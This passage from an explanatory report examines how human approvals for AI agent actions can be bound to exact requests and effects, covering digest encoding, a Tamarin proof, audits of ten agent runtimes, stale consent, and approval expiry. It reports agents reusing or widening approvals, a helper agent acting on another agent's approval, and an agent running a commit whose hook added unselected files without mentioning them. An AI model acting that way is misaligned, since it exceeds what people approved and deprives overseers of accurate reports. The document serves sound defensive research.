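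Gervais suggests that product teams test the whole process themselves. They should start with a valid confirmation, then change the destination, broaden the permissions, substitute another file or let the approval expire. The system should reject each changed request unless the original approval explicitly allowed the change. He also recommends trying to use one confirmation twice, or with a service it wasn't issued for.

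### Ambiguous encodings and missing fields

A digest is computed from written data, so the protection depends on how well that data represents the request. Some programs write the number forty as "40" and others as "40.0". If the approval uses one form and the check uses the other, the same request gets two different digests, and the gateway refuses a legitimate refund. This kind of failure is a nuisance, but it doesn't send money to the wrong place. Writing the amount as a whole number of cents avoids it.

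It's more serious when two different requests get the same digest because they look identical once written down. Suppose software joins the account number and the amount without marking the boundary between them. Account 12 with an amount of 345 becomes "12345", and so does account 123 with an amount of 45. Any digest method, however strong, will produce the same digest for both because the input is the same. Labelling each field, as in the refund above, prevents this, which is why ASU labels the fields in the data that the phone signs.

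ASU also standardises some values before computing the digest. It writes file locations in full, puts email addresses in lower case and stores a command as a list of separate parts. Without the full location, the same text, "report.txt", could refer to different files depending on the folder in which the command runs.

A digest protects only the fields it is computed from. If the refund's canonical form left out the currency, refunds of 40 euros and 40 pounds would have the same digest. A field might be missing because a designer thought it was unimportant, or because the tool gained a new option after the approval system was built. ASU handles this with a closed list of allowed fields for each tool. It refuses any request with an unlisted field or more than one amount. If a tool has no such list, its requests always go to a person, with a warning.

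Even with a closed list, a request may leave an optional field empty, and the executing software may fill it in with a default, as Citibank's did with the Revlon payment. The digest then covers the empty field but not the value that replaces it. A gateway can avoid this by writing out the defaults before computing the digest, so that the approver signs the values the software will use.

### Seven properties and a machine-checked proof

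Kodathala and colleagues argue that an approval protects an action only under two conditions. An attacker who takes over the agent must be unable to produce the approval, and the approval must be for exactly the action that runs. They expand this into seven properties:

1. **Agent independence.** Nothing the agent controls can read, forge, answer or replay the approval, or tamper with its display.
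2. **Effect binding.** The executed request has the same digest as the approved one, and the approver's signature covers that digest.
3. **Freshness and single use.** Each approval has a nonce and an expiry time, and permits at most one execution.
4. **Trusted rendering.** Trusted code produces everything on the approval screen from the request itself, apart from one area labelled as the agent's explanation. Different requests must also look different.
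5. **Non-repudiation.** An outsider who has only the approver's public key can verify that her device signed this digest for this approval.
6. **Scope integrity.** A standing permission covers only requests that match every approved value, except for fields that it explicitly leaves open within limits.
7. **Flood resistance.** The agent can't get its way by sending so many requests that somebody eventually approves one.

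Here, "effect" means the full request with its arguments, a narrower meaning than elsewhere in this subject. It doesn't include the change the request makes in the world, so an approval could have all seven properties and still permit an unchanged request whose consequences have grown since the approver saw it.

The researchers checked the design with Tamarin, a program that analyses security protocols mathematically. They gave it a simplified model of ASU in which an adversary controls the agent. The adversary writes every request and explanation, sees everything the gateway returns, and can send the gateway any message. Tamarin tries either to prove that a given statement holds for any number of sessions or to find an attack that makes it false.

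Tamarin checked 53 statements, called lemmas, across seven models, and every verdict matched the researchers' expectations. Some of the lemmas concern weaker designs that the researchers expected to fail, so the results are not 53 guarantees about ASU. For instance, when the researchers removed the step that uses up an approval, the design lost only single use. When an approval named only the run, it could still be used just once, but Tamarin found ways to use it for a different request.

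The most important lemma is that whenever a request runs, the person approved that same request beforehand. The proof needs three assumptions:

- **The person decides from the trusted part of the screen.** If she relies on the agent's explanation instead, she may believe she is approving a payment of 5 to a friend while she approves 500 to a stranger.
- **Only the owner of a device can register the first passkey for an account.** Otherwise the agent could register its own and approve its own requests.
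- **The approval page is honest.** It has to show the request that the phone is about to sign. Passkeys don't display what they sign, so a dishonest page could show one request and have the phone sign another.

Some of the other lemmas need fewer assumptions. The single-use lemma needs none, and the proof that the approver's device signed the executed request needs only the assumption about registration. That proof therefore still holds when the agent has misled the approver. The signature then correctly covers the payment of 500, but she thought she was agreeing to 5, so on O'Neill's account she hasn't consented to it.

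The model also omits nonces and expiry times, because each approval's unique identifier replaces them in the model. That is reasonable for preventing reuse, but the proof does not establish that an approval stops working when it expires. The proof also covers only the model, which the actual program may not match in every detail. The researchers wrote 410 test functions for the program and its experiments, which helps, but tests can miss errors that a proof would exclude.

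### What ten agent runtimes do

Developers mostly get approval steps from a runtime, a ready-made toolkit that runs an agent and can pause it. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten runtimes. They tested nine with small programs that replaced the language model with a fixed stand-in, so that the results wouldn't depend on a model's behavior. They examined the tenth, OpenClaw, by reading its released code. One of the ten, smolagents, has no built-in approval step.

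The researchers could measure binding in eight cases. A runtime passed if neither someone able to resume the paused run nor someone able to edit its stored data could change what would execute after the approval. It passed partially if only the person editing the data could change the action, and failed if the person resuming the run could. They didn't count changes by the approver, who may have good reason to correct an amount before accepting it.

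| Runtime | Is the approval bound to the content? | Does it work only once? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Pass | Partial |
| AutoGen, code approval | Pass | Pass |
| MCP Python SDK | Pass | Not applicable |
| Google ADK | Partial | Partial |
| LangGraph | Fail | Partial |
| Agno | Fail | Partial |
| Pydantic AI | Fail | Partial |
| CrewAI, check before each call | Fail, low severity | Pass |

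The three that passed use different methods. OpenAI's toolkit ties each call's identifier to one canonical set of arguments and rejects a resumed run if the arguments differ. AutoGen runs exactly the code the person approved. The toolkit for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside tools, keeps the arguments on the server while the person decides.

A system can pass a binding test even if the person doesn't know what she is approving. In a separate test of MCP, two payments of very different sizes to different accounts produced identical approval prompts, so the person couldn't tell which payment each prompt was for. The arguments didn't change while the approval waited, and both payments went through once accepted.

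The "partial" results for single use share a cause. In five runtimes, only the run's saved state records that an approval has been used. If the run goes back to an earlier saved state, the approval counts as unused and the action can execute again. This can happen without an attacker, since restoring an earlier state is a normal way to recover from a crash. Recording a nonce outside the run would prevent the repeat execution. OpenAI's toolkit passed the binding test but still has this weakness, so developers need to check binding and single use separately.

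The researchers tested seven runtimes for flooding, and none limited how many requests an agent could make. They also judged, from reading the software's interfaces, that no runtime produces a signed record an outsider could verify. They left such judgments out of their counts, which seems right because different readers could reach different conclusions.

The audit has several limits, most of which the researchers acknowledge. They wrote test procedures for Claude Code, Codex CLI and Cursor, three proprietary coding agents, but did not run them, so the results don't show how well those products bind approvals. The audit covers each runtime's documented approval step, and a careful development team could add the missing protections around it. The results may also go out of date quickly, although new releases don't always fix the problem. An earlier researcher had reported that approved actions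 could be changed in Agno versions up to 3.0.9, and Kodathala and colleagues found the same problem in 3.1.3, the latest version they tested.

ASU's good results also deserve some caution, because the same people defined the properties, designed the attacks and built the system that resists them. They acknowledge that their simulated attacker used one technique in each scenario, and that an attacker who tried everything might find weaknesses they missed. The runtime results are more convincing on this point, since other people built those systems and the tests compare what was approved with what ran.

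### Microsoft's action-bound approvals

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit has an approval design similar to ASU's. Microsoft (2026) describes the toolkit as open-source software that enforces policies, manages identities and isolates execution for running agents. The approval design dates from a June 2026 decision record, ADR 0030. Kodathala and colleagues summarised the record and tested its implementation.

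The toolkit computes a digest of the whole action, uses up the approval when the action runs, and does not proceed if validation fails. It keeps a log in which each entry depends on the one before. Where a step requires a human decision, a language model's opinion can't replace it. When the researchers changed an action after approval, the toolkit detected the mismatch and stopped. They rated it the strongest of the designs by others that they tested.

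The toolkit differs from ASU mainly in that the approver's device doesn't sign the action, and the surrounding application must produce the approval screen and limit the number of requests. In one test, the toolkit accepted 50 pending requests. This may be enough for a company that trusts its own servers and only wants to prevent changes after approval. It is less suitable for a company that expects to show an approval to a court or a customer, because the company's own records would be the only evidence that the person had agreed.

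The researchers also found the encoding problem with "40" and "40.0" in Microsoft's software, which writes decimal numbers in Python's style rather than following the JSON Canonicalization Scheme. A checker written in another language would have computed a different digest for three of five sample numbers. The project documents this difference, which causes valid approvals to be refused rather than invalid ones to be accepted.

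### Rich Authorization Requests

Many websites and apps already use OAuth, a standard that lets a person give one service limited access to an account at another. When the person approves a request, the service receives an access token, a piece of data it presents each time it uses that access. In its original form, OAuth describes the permission with short labels such as "read profile", which are not specific enough for a payment.

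*OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, by Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, lets a service include a structured description of what it wants to do in its authorization request. The main example is a transfer of 123.50 euros to "Merchant A", with the account number and a payment reference. The authorization server, which handles consent, asks the person to approve the request based on these details. It then issues a token associated with the details and enforces the consent together with the server that makes the payment.

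The standard requires the authorization server to reject any request that has an unknown type, unknown fields, missing required fields or invalid values. ASU's closed lists give it the same protection. The standard also recommends type names that people can copy without ambiguity, since some characters look identical but have different codes.

Precise fields can still combine in ways a person might not expect. In one of the standard's examples, a service requests "read" and "write" for "contacts" and "photos" in a single description, which covers all four combinations. A service that needs only to read contacts and write photos has to send two descriptions. Both versions use the same four words, so someone who approves the combined one may well have the narrower one in mind.

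Each service defines what the fields mean. The standard has no common way to describe the types of request a server accepts, so developers have to agree on them separately (Zehavi, 2026). Zehavi's draft proposal, *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling*, would let software look up the types a server accepts.

For the same reason, the standard offers no general method for comparing two requests, and it warns that checking whether they are identical is usually not enough. Suppose a person has approved "write" access to a service where writing includes reading. If the app later requests only read access, the server should grant it without asking her again. But the two requests have different digests, so ASU would treat the second as a mismatch. That is right for a one-time payment, because a refund smaller than the approved one is still a different refund, but with continuing access to an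 account, people would have to approve again what they had already allowed.

Rich Authorization Requests therefore fix what the person is asked to approve, but they restrict how the approval can be used afterwards less than ASU does. Kodathala and colleagues note that systems using them for approvals on a separate device produce a bearer token, which works for whoever holds it, rather than the person's signature over the details. The example token in the standard lasts an hour. A bank that accepted such a token for the 123.50 euro payment to Merchant A would need its own rule to avoid making the payment twice.

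## Should an approval cover the command or its effect?

Suppose the shop had put its complaints agent behind a gateway like ASU. With some fields left out, the canonical form of the refund request might be:

`{"operation":"refund","orders_where":"flag=faulty"}`

The request contains no order numbers, so its digest is the same at 14:00 as when the manager's phone signed it. The gateway works as designed, and the shop pays 31 customers.

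The approval could instead cover the effect, which here is 12 particular refunds and their amounts. The software would then have to work out the effect before the manager decides and check it again before paying.

### How one command can have several effects

*Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, uses the term "stale consent" for cases where an approved call has a different effect from the one the person approved. The first five causes below come from the paper. The examples are invented.

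- **Queries that run again.** The search for faulty orders finds 12 at 10:00 and 31 at 14:00.
- **Aliases.** The agent asks to email "suppliers-eu", a mailing list that three more firms have joined since the approval.
- **Default values.** A calendar invitation doesn't specify who can see it, so the calendar applies the company's default, which an administrator has just changed from private to public.
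- **Pointers to changing resources.** The agent asks to send customers the file at a certain link. The link stays the same when somebody uploads a new version.
- **Drift in other data.** The agent asks to take 10% off the current price of a kettle, and a colleague has meanwhile put the kettle on sale.
- **Triggered scripts.** Saving a record or some code starts another program, which makes changes of its own.

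Some of these problems disappear if the software replaces the vague part of a request with the specific items it refers to before asking for approval. For the refund, it would replace "flag=faulty" with 12 order numbers. *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* calls this resolved-argument approval and found that it worked well where it could be used, which was only 49.0% of the cases tested. Even there, it let through unsafe effects that came from default values and changing pointers. For example, a request may give a document's exact identifier, but somebody can still rewrite the document after the approval.

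A tool may also accept only a name or a search, so there is no way to enter the order numbers. The researchers compared four tool designs and found that tools that accept names or searches created substantially more opportunities for stale consent than tools that take concrete values. The shop's easiest improvement may therefore be a refund tool that accepts only order numbers and amounts.

### Approving the result of a trial run

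The same paper introduces EffectGuard, a layer of software that works with any model and sits between the agent and its tools. It would handle the refund in three steps:

1. **Trial run.** The software works out what the action would change, without changing anything. It finds 12 refunds worth 480 euros.
2. **Approval.** The manager approves those 12 refunds.
3. **Revalidation.** Immediately before execution, the software works out the effect again and checks that it stays within the approved one. The 31 refunds don't, so it stops.

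The new effect may be smaller than the approved one. If two customers have withdrawn their complaints by 14:00, the search returns 10 orders, all among the approved 12, and the refunds go ahead.

The researchers tested EffectGuard on 1,377 valid proposals generated by language models in four test domains. Approving the command let through unsafe, broadened effects in 7.8% of proposals. The rate was the same for approvals of a tool, a session or the exact arguments. That makes sense, because in these cases the arguments stay the same while the effect grows. EffectGuard let none of these effects through and blocked no harmless actions.

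The 7.8% depends on how often things changed in the test domains, so it isn't an estimate for ordinary offices. The system was designed to catch broadened effects, so it is unsurprising that it caught them. It also blocked nothing needlessly, which is more informative because a simpler safeguard in the same experiment did block harmless actions.

One weakness of this rule is that making only some of the approved changes can also do harm. Suppose an agent asks to move a customer's balance to a new account and close the old one. If the old account closes but the transfer doesn't happen, every change made was approved, but the customer can't get at her money. An approval for this kind of action should require that either all of the changes happen or none do.

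### How much has to stay the same?

The simpler safeguard is snapshot locking, in which the software records the state of the data at approval and does not act if that state has changed. UT Austin's lecture recommends a similar sequence. The agent prepares an exact intent from a snapshot, a person approves the intent's digest, and the software verifies that nothing has changed before it acts.

This is safe as long as the snapshot includes everything the action depends on, because the action then has the effect the approver saw. But harmless changes can also block the action. If the snapshot covers all the shop's order data, one customer correcting her phone number at 13:58 stops all 12 refunds.

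The table shows what the shop's software would do at 14:00 under each kind of approval, depending on what had happened since the manager's decision.

| What the approval covers | 19 more orders match | Two customers withdraw their complaints | A customer corrects her phone number |
|---|---|---|---|
| The command | Pays 31 | Pays 10 | Pays 12 |
| A list of 12 order numbers | Pays 12 | Pays 12 | Pays 12 |
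| A snapshot of all order data | Stops | Stops | Stops |
| The effect, which may shrink but not grow | Stops | Pays 10 | Pays 12 |

The list of order numbers works best when more orders match, because the 12 customers get their money without another approval. However, it also pays the two customers who have withdrawn their complaints. The manager approved exactly these payments, but the reason for paying those two customers no longer applies. Invoice 4711 had the same problem when its vendor was added to the blocklist. The software must therefore check the facts that justified the action as well as its effect.

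Terraform, a widely used tool for managing cloud servers and networks, has long used a form of snapshot locking. An engineer can save a plan that lists what Terraform would create, change or destroy, have a colleague review it, and then apply it. Terraform keeps its own record of the infrastructure, with a serial number that rises whenever the record changes. If the number has risen since the engineer made the plan, Terraform rejects the plan as stale, even if the change concerned an unrelated server. The check can also miss relevant changes. If somebody alters a server directly through the cloud provider's website, Terraform's record stays the same, so Terraform still treats the plan as current.

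Databases often use a narrower check. Each record has a version number, and a program that read order 2217 at version 7 sends an instruction to mark it as refunded only if it is still at version 7. If somebody has changed the order, the database writes nothing and the program has to read it again. The database performs the check and the write as one step, so the order can't change between them. Changes to other orders don't block the write. But checking the versions of 12 orders doesn't detect a thirteenth that now matches the search, so the program also has to specify the 12 orders rather than run the search again.

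Software teams face both kinds of change when they review code. On GitHub, a project can require a colleague's approval before new code joins the main version, and an optional setting dismisses existing approvals when the author changes the proposed code. Even a spelling correction can cancel an approval this way. The setting doesn't cover changes to the main version, such as someone renaming a function that the approved code uses. For those, GitHub has a separate option that requires the author to bring the proposal up to date with the main version before merging, so that automatic tests run on the combined code.

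*LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a compromise for agents. Each snapshot has a revision number that changes only when the state the permission depends on changes, and a person's confirmation is valid once, for one exact proposal at one revision. In the shop, new complaint flags would change the revision number, but a corrected phone number wouldn't. The drawback is that somebody has to decide which data is relevant for each type of action.

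### Agents acting on pages that keep changing

Agents can also act too late on their own checks, as Lilienthal and Hong found in *Mind the Gap* (2025). Their benchmark, TOCTOU-Bench, has 66 tasks drawn from banking, travel, messaging and office software. Hand-labelling showed that in 56 of these tasks, the correct sequence of steps left a possible gap between check and action.

The countermeasures in *Mind the Gap* were rewriting the user's instructions, monitoring the state for changes, and fusing tools so that a check and the action that depends on it run together. Automatic detection was at most 25% accurate, and the number of vulnerable plans fell by only 3%. These results help explain why the combined measures left most vulnerabilities in place, even though they greatly shortened the window between check and action.

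Browser agents, which operate websites for their users, face a harder version of the problem because web pages change constantly. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the Forbes homepage. An agent decides to click a link, an advertisement loads over the same spot while the agent is still planning, and the click opens the advertisement.

The researchers tested 10 open-source agents on nine constructed pages and five real websites. Seven failed in all 14 cases. The other three identified buttons by their place in the page's code instead of their position on the screen, which protected them when the layout changed, but they still failed when a value changed. In one case, an agent was told to buy a ticket if it cost at most $600. It saw a price of $500, but the price rose to $700 before it bought the ticket. The agent pressed the right button even though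 the ticket was now over the limit. The shop would have the same problem if its approval listed the correct order numbers but left out the amounts.

As a remedy, Jiang and colleagues modified one of the agents to watch the page while it planned and to check for changes immediately before acting. They ran each of the 14 cases 10 times. Without the check, every case led to a failure. Instructions warning the agent about page updates made no measurable difference. With the check, there were no failures, and each step took less than 0.05 seconds longer.

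A gap of about 0.13 seconds remains between the check and the click, compared with roughly 10 seconds of planning before. The agent also pauses for harmless changes, such as a refreshed advertisement, much as snapshot locking stops the refunds over a changed phone number. The researchers suggest that browsers could let an agent submit an action with a condition, and carry out the action only if the condition still holds. This would work like a database's version check and close the remaining gap.

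### Effects that were there from the start

Rechecking can only detect what has changed since the approval. It doesn't help if the effect was always larger than the approver realized. In *Approval Laundering*, Wang (2026) studied both problems in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, using harmless tasks and no attacker. The title refers to cases where the software does something other than what a person approved, without asking again.

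In the main example, a developer approves the exact command `git commit -m "wip"`, which saves selected changes to a project's history. The project's hook, a script that runs automatically before each commit, adds every changed file, so the commit includes edits to a file of rough notes that the developer hadn't selected. The agent runs the approved command without altering the files it names or mentioning the notes.

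This happened in 9 of 20 runs (45%, with a 95% confidence interval of 26% to 66%). In 10 other runs, the agent tried a narrower command, such as one limited to a single file, and Claude Code refused it because it didn't match the approved text. The agent attempted no commit in the remaining run. Strict comparison of commands therefore blocked the narrower requests but allowed the broader effect.

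Wang measured this and several other mismatches, then replayed the recorded runs to see which actions a defence called Approval Token would have stopped. The token is a code, computed with a secret key, that covers the person, agent, session, tool, arguments, permitted scope and expiry time.

| Mismatch | Without the token | With the token |
|---|---|---|
| An approved test command reads a file that the approval doesn't mention | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
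| A hook widens an approved commit | 9 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| An approval from an earlier session permits an action in a later one | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| A helper agent acts on the main agent's approval | 18 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
| The agent uses a tool that nobody approved | 0 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
| An approved command name starts a different program | 20 of 20 | Not tested |
| The description doesn't name the file that the command touches | 2 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

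The token stopped the helper agent and the later session because their identifiers differed from those in the approval. It couldn't stop the hook, because every field in the commit request matched the approved request and the extra change happened after the command had started. It did block one hook run, but only because the agent had added a second, harmless command after the approved one. A more detailed digest of the request would also fail to stop changes that a hook makes after the command starts.

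Wang acknowledges the study's limits. The rates come from constructed environments, including the planted hook, so they don't predict how often these mismatches occur elsewhere. The test of later sessions used an invented identifier for the earlier session, rather than a real approval given in one session and used in another. Every run in the main study also received a summary of the preceding session, so the runs may have influenced one another. The figures cover one product and one model, and come from a working draft from September 2026.

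The results also depend on Wang's definition of what the developer had permitted. Under the study's policy, an approval permits what its text names and what the command directly produces, but excludes one designated file or change in each scenario. Wang didn't ask developers whether they would read their approvals this way. A developer who had written the hook herself might say she wanted every changed file included. She would probably be right under Dougherty's evidence account, since the hook would be good evidence of what she meant. It would be poor evidence if a colleague had added it years ago and she didn't know about it. The 45% therefore measures departures from Wang's policy, and real developers might have accepted some of those commits.

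Comparing the project before and after approval wouldn't have exposed the problem, because the hook was there both times. Wang suggests that, before the person approves, a check should examine what existing hooks and scripts would do, but hasn't built one. EffectGuard's trial run might do this if it included the hook. A preview that listed only the files selected so far would leave out the notes.

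### Checking changes before they become permanent

A database can go further than a preview by making the real changes in a transaction, which keeps them private until the database commits them. Zhang and colleagues use this in their system, EffectMatch. Suppose the application approves one change to invoice 4711, from "pending" to "paid". EffectMatch runs the command in a transaction and records every change that results, including any made by a trigger. If a trigger also creates a notification, the record contains two changes but the approval covers only one, so EffectMatch cancels both. If the recorded changes match the approval, EffectMatch commits the transaction it checked. The tables stay locked throughout the check, so their data can't change before the commit.

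A comparison is useful only if the record is complete. Before running the command, EffectMatch therefore checks that it can record or block every route by which the command could make a lasting change, such as another table or a network connection. If it cannot, it does not run the command.

The researchers tested EffectMatch on three public database tasks, using hidden triggers to add a write, remove a row or alter a value in 27 runs. A rule checker that saw only the submitted commands let all 27 through, because the commands were unchanged. EffectMatch stopped all 27 and completed all nine runs without a fault. It also stopped all 117 incorrect results on 12 business tasks.

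EffectMatch was more lenient than an ordinary safeguard when a mistake didn't change the result. In 27 runs, the agent's software repeated a write but still reached the approved result. EffectMatch accepted all 27, while the safeguard, which cancelled the work after any tool error, rejected 12 of them.

Another of their experiments shows why a more careful approver can't solve the whole problem. The researchers made 38 pairs of actions in which one action was harmless and the other had a hidden extra effect, but everything an approver could see beforehand was identical. Accepting a pair therefore let the hidden effect through, and refusing it blocked the harmless action. The language model GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as the approver, accepted eight pairs and withheld approval from the other 30. It allowed eight harmless actions and prevented 30 hidden effects, so it decided 38 of the 76 actions correctly.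 Any other approver with the same information would get the same total. A check of the actual changes got all 76 right.

EffectMatch requires the effect to match the approved one exactly, while EffectGuard allows it to shrink. An exact match would protect the customer whose old account closed without a transfer, but it would stop the shop from paying 10 of the 12 refunds. The better rule depends on whether the parts of an action make sense separately.

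In practice, it is harder to decide who should write down the approved effect. Zhang and colleagues wrote it themselves for 15 of the tasks, using the request, the initial data and the business rules. For a larger test with 206 tasks, they used the saved results of earlier correct runs. They don't let the agent define the approved effect, since it would then be approving its own work. It would be much less work for a shop to take the list from a trial run, as EffectGuard does. But if the trial run includes an unwanted notification and the manager overlooks it, she approves that too.

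Speed is a smaller concern. In a test on a local database, checking the routes for lasting changes raised the median time from 13 to 29 milliseconds. The shop couldn't hold a transaction open from 10:00 until the manager came back, because other staff need the order data. It would have to do a trial run at 10:00, ask for approval, and then run the real transaction and the comparison at 14:00.

Even an exact match covers only one action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that an action can be acceptable alone and still complete something the user has forbidden. For instance, a shop might forbid giving customers' addresses to suppliers, but allow its agent to copy the addresses into a shared folder and later to give a supplier access to that folder. Each action looks acceptable alone, but together they give the supplier the addresses. The paper's system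 tracks where data came from and works out the combined consequence of the pending action and earlier ones. When the researchers used it to block actions, it sharply reduced unsafe effects.

### When no trial run is possible

Many services have no equivalent of a private transaction. An email provider can't send a message provisionally, and a payment company may execute a request as soon as it arrives. Running an unfamiliar script to find out what it does may cause the effect the approver is supposed to decide on. Sometimes nobody can know the effect in advance, as when an agent orders shares at whatever price the market offers.

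For such services, EffectMatch constructs the request from the approved content, so that the agent can't add anything, and then reads the result back. To do this, it must hold the only credentials, and the service must recognize repeated requests. When it has less control, EffectMatch limits the requests that pass through it and examines whatever evidence is available afterwards. In a test with GitHub, the researchers made a separate change to a title after each of 40 requests. EffectMatch detected every mismatch and held back the next step, but the wrong titles stayed on GitHub. Undoing an effect is a new action and needs its own approval.

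*AID-Guard* (Tong, Dai and Guo, 2026) relies more on the outside service. The system checks the exact request again just before the service acts. If the approval depends on data that can change, the service must also enforce a condition, such as an unchanged version number, an ETag (a version label for web resources) or a lock. This works like the database's version check, except that another company carries it out. This protection is unavailable if the service doesn't support such conditions.

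AID-Guard also treats an approval as used when it can't tell whether the request succeeded. If a user approves one reimbursement email and the provider's reply gets lost, the email may have gone out, so AID-Guard doesn't send another. It permits a replacement only after the provider has confirmed that the email wasn't sent and has blocked the original request from taking effect later.

The researchers ran 210 trials in the test mode of Stripe, a payment company, and every result matched their predictions. In 30 further trials, they tried to confirm and cancel the same payment at overlapping times. The cancellation succeeded each time, and no payment went through. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove Stripe handles every possible timing correctly.

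Strict approvals can also stop an agent from doing its job. In a separate experiment, Tong and colleagues limited agents to calls that exactly matched an approved list, and each call could be made only once. One model completed 41 of 48 harmless tasks without the restriction and 20 with it, and another went from 42 to 25. In 33 of the 38 new failures, the agent called an approved function with different arguments. A person might have accepted some of those arguments, but they weren't on the list, which came from the benchmark's reference solutions.

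The researchers then allowed values to vary within set types and permitted three uses. The models completed 22 and 26 tasks, compared with 12 and 17 in a fresh run of the strict version. None of the 864 attack episodes produced an unsafe effect. The exact size of the improvement is uncertain because the models' answers vary between runs, but the results suggest that approvals can leave some details open without losing all protection.

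When nobody can preview an effect, the approver can still put limits on it. A share order can include a maximum price. An email can wait in an outbox for ten minutes so that someone can cancel it. The shop can send the payment company 12 separate requests, each with an order number, an amount and a key that prevents a second payment, instead of one request to refund every order with a certain flag. If the payment company supports this, the shop can also make each request conditional on the order's version. Then, if one order has changed since the manager looked at it, that refund fails and the other 11 refunds still go through.

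## How long should an approval stay valid?

The manager approved the shop's refund request 3 hours and 55 minutes after it was made, and the software acted on her approval five minutes later. A system needs a limit on the first wait, to control how old the facts can be when somebody decides, and a limit on the second, to control how long the software may rely on the decision. It helps to think of these limits as two clocks, a request clock and an approval clock.

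### What each clock measures

CIBA, a standard for confirming things on a phone, has both time limits. *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow* (Fernandez, Walter and colleagues, 2021) describes how a business can ask for a customer's approval on her phone while she deals with it some other way, such as through a call centre, at a bank counter or at a till. The business sends its request to an identity provider, a service that checks who people are, and the provider contacts her phone.

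The provider must tell the business how many seconds the request will last, counted from when the provider receives it. In the standard's example, this is 120 seconds. If the business collects the result itself, it must do so within that time, so a customer who confirms after 110 seconds leaves it ten seconds to do so. If the business tries after the request has expired, it gets an error. It also can't collect the same result twice.

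The result includes an access token with its own lifetime, which is also 120 seconds in the example. This lifetime sets how long the approval stays valid. However, the example also includes a refresh token, which normally lets a business get new access tokens without asking the customer again. If a provider issues one, the permission can last much longer than two minutes.

When the request clock runs out, the software should close the request without taking the action and tell the agent that nobody answered, so the agent doesn't mistake the silence for a refusal. The agent can then reasonably ask again with fresh facts, but resending a request that someone had refused would be pestering.

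When an approval's deadline passes, the approval should stop working, even though its signature is still mathematically valid. The software then has to ask for a new decision. The deadline should be part of the content the approver signs, as in ASU, so that nobody can extend it afterwards.

Designers also have to decide whether an action must start or finish before its approval expires. The choice hardly matters for a single refund. But a job that sends thousands of payments could start a minute before its approval expires and still be running hours later, so the software should check that the approval is still valid before each payment.

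### Why silence isn't a yes

Treating a missed deadline as approval would keep work moving, but O'Neill's objection to tacit consent applies, because an approver who hasn't answered may be on holiday.

An organisation that needs quick decisions can send unanswered requests to someone more senior. On 28 September 2026, the US Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, signed a memo meant to get anti-drone equipment to troops faster. If an approval authority doesn't respond within 30 days, the requester must notify the secretary's front office, according to Executive Gov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The equipment still needs approval after the deadline passes. The memo also tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment.

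Sometimes waiting is the dangerous option, as when an agent finds at 3 a.m. that someone is emptying a customer's account. The organisation should decide in advance what the agent may do in such a case. Hospitals for US veterans have a rule of this kind, which appears in eCFR's *Informed consent and advance directives*, part of the online edition of US federal regulations. Staff may treat a patient without express consent if three conditions hold:

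- The patient needs immediate care to preserve life or prevent serious harm to health.
- The patient can't consent.
- Nobody can consent on the patient's behalf, or waiting for that person would increase the danger.

The exception depends on the emergency. A patient who simply hasn't returned a form by Friday doesn't meet it.

### Why an unchanged request can still go out of date

Even an approval that is valid only for one exact request may need a time limit, because the facts behind the request can change while its content stays the same. This happened when the vendor of invoice 4711 went on the blocklist.

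Revalidation can catch this if someone has connected the blocklist to the payment software. An expiry window doesn't detect changes, but it limits the damage even from those that nobody thought to check for.

The approver may also change her mind, perhaps because she was in a generous mood when she approved the action or has talked to a colleague since. No database contains this information until she tells somebody, and she may not think to do so if she has forgotten that an approval from last week has yet to take effect.

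In contract law, an offer can lapse if it isn't accepted within a reasonable time. LawTeacher's *Ramsgate Victoria Hotel v Montefiore* (2021) recounts an 1866 case in which Mr Montefiore offered in June to buy shares in a hotel at a certain price, and paid a deposit. The hotel accepted about six months later, when the shares had fallen in value and he no longer wanted them. The court held that more than a reasonable time had passed and his offer had lapsed, so he didn't have to buy.

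The terms of Montefiore's offer had not changed, but the market and his wishes had. He didn't need to withdraw the offer, because an offer lapses automatically. Strictly, an offer is more like a request waiting for an answer than an approval waiting to be carried out. But Montefiore complained, as an approver would, that somebody had acted too late on what he had once been willing to do.

A reasonable time for accepting an offer depends on what is for sale. An offer to buy fish expires sooner than an offer to buy a field. A court can decide afterwards what was reasonable, based on the facts of the case, but approval software needs a time limit set in advance.

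### Fixed periods and fresh confirmation in medicine

Under the eCFR rule for veterans' hospitals, a signed consent form is valid for 60 calendar days. The rule requires a signature only for certain treatments, such as those that need sedation or carry a significant risk of complications. For low-risk care, a note in the patient's record is enough.

*Medical* (2006), a final rule on consent from the Department of Veterans Affairs, doubled the time consent stays valid from 30 days to 60. Patients' conditions presumably kept changing as fast as before, so 60 days is not a natural limit.

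The 60-day limit has two exceptions. When a plan involves several treatments, staff needn't repeat the consent process after 60 days if treatment is going as planned. Staff must start a new consent process sooner if the patient's condition changes in a way that might alter the decision.

In England, medical consent generally remains valid indefinitely unless the person withdraws it, according to the Department of Health's 2009 *Reference guide to consent for examination or treatment*. But staff should reconfirm it if new information about the treatment emerges, and may need to seek it again if the patient's condition has changed significantly. After a significant delay, the guide recommends checking that the person still wants to go ahead even if there is nothing new to tell them, which can reveal a change of mind that no record would show.

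The guide also warns of "real doubt" about whether consent is valid if staff first ask for it just before an operation, when the patient may feel especially vulnerable. It recommends asking well in advance and checking again before the procedure starts. An agent that first asks for approval while a delivery driver waits at the gate puts similar pressure on the approver. It would do better to send the order for approval that morning and ask for a quick confirmation when the truck arrives.

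Doctors in the UK have a more detailed list of reasons to look again. GMC's *Decision making and consent*, from the General Medical Council, the doctors' regulator, advises reviewing a decision immediately before treatment. It considers this particularly important in six situations, most of which have an obvious equivalent in the shop:

| Reason to review a patient's decision | Equivalent for a refund |
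|---|---|
| A colleague had the original discussion | The request has passed from one manager to another |
| Significant time has passed | The approval is from last week |
| The patient's condition has changed | The customer has received a replacement |
| The patient may have changed their mind | The manager has since rejected similar refunds |
| Some aspect of the treatment has changed | The refund would now go to a different account |
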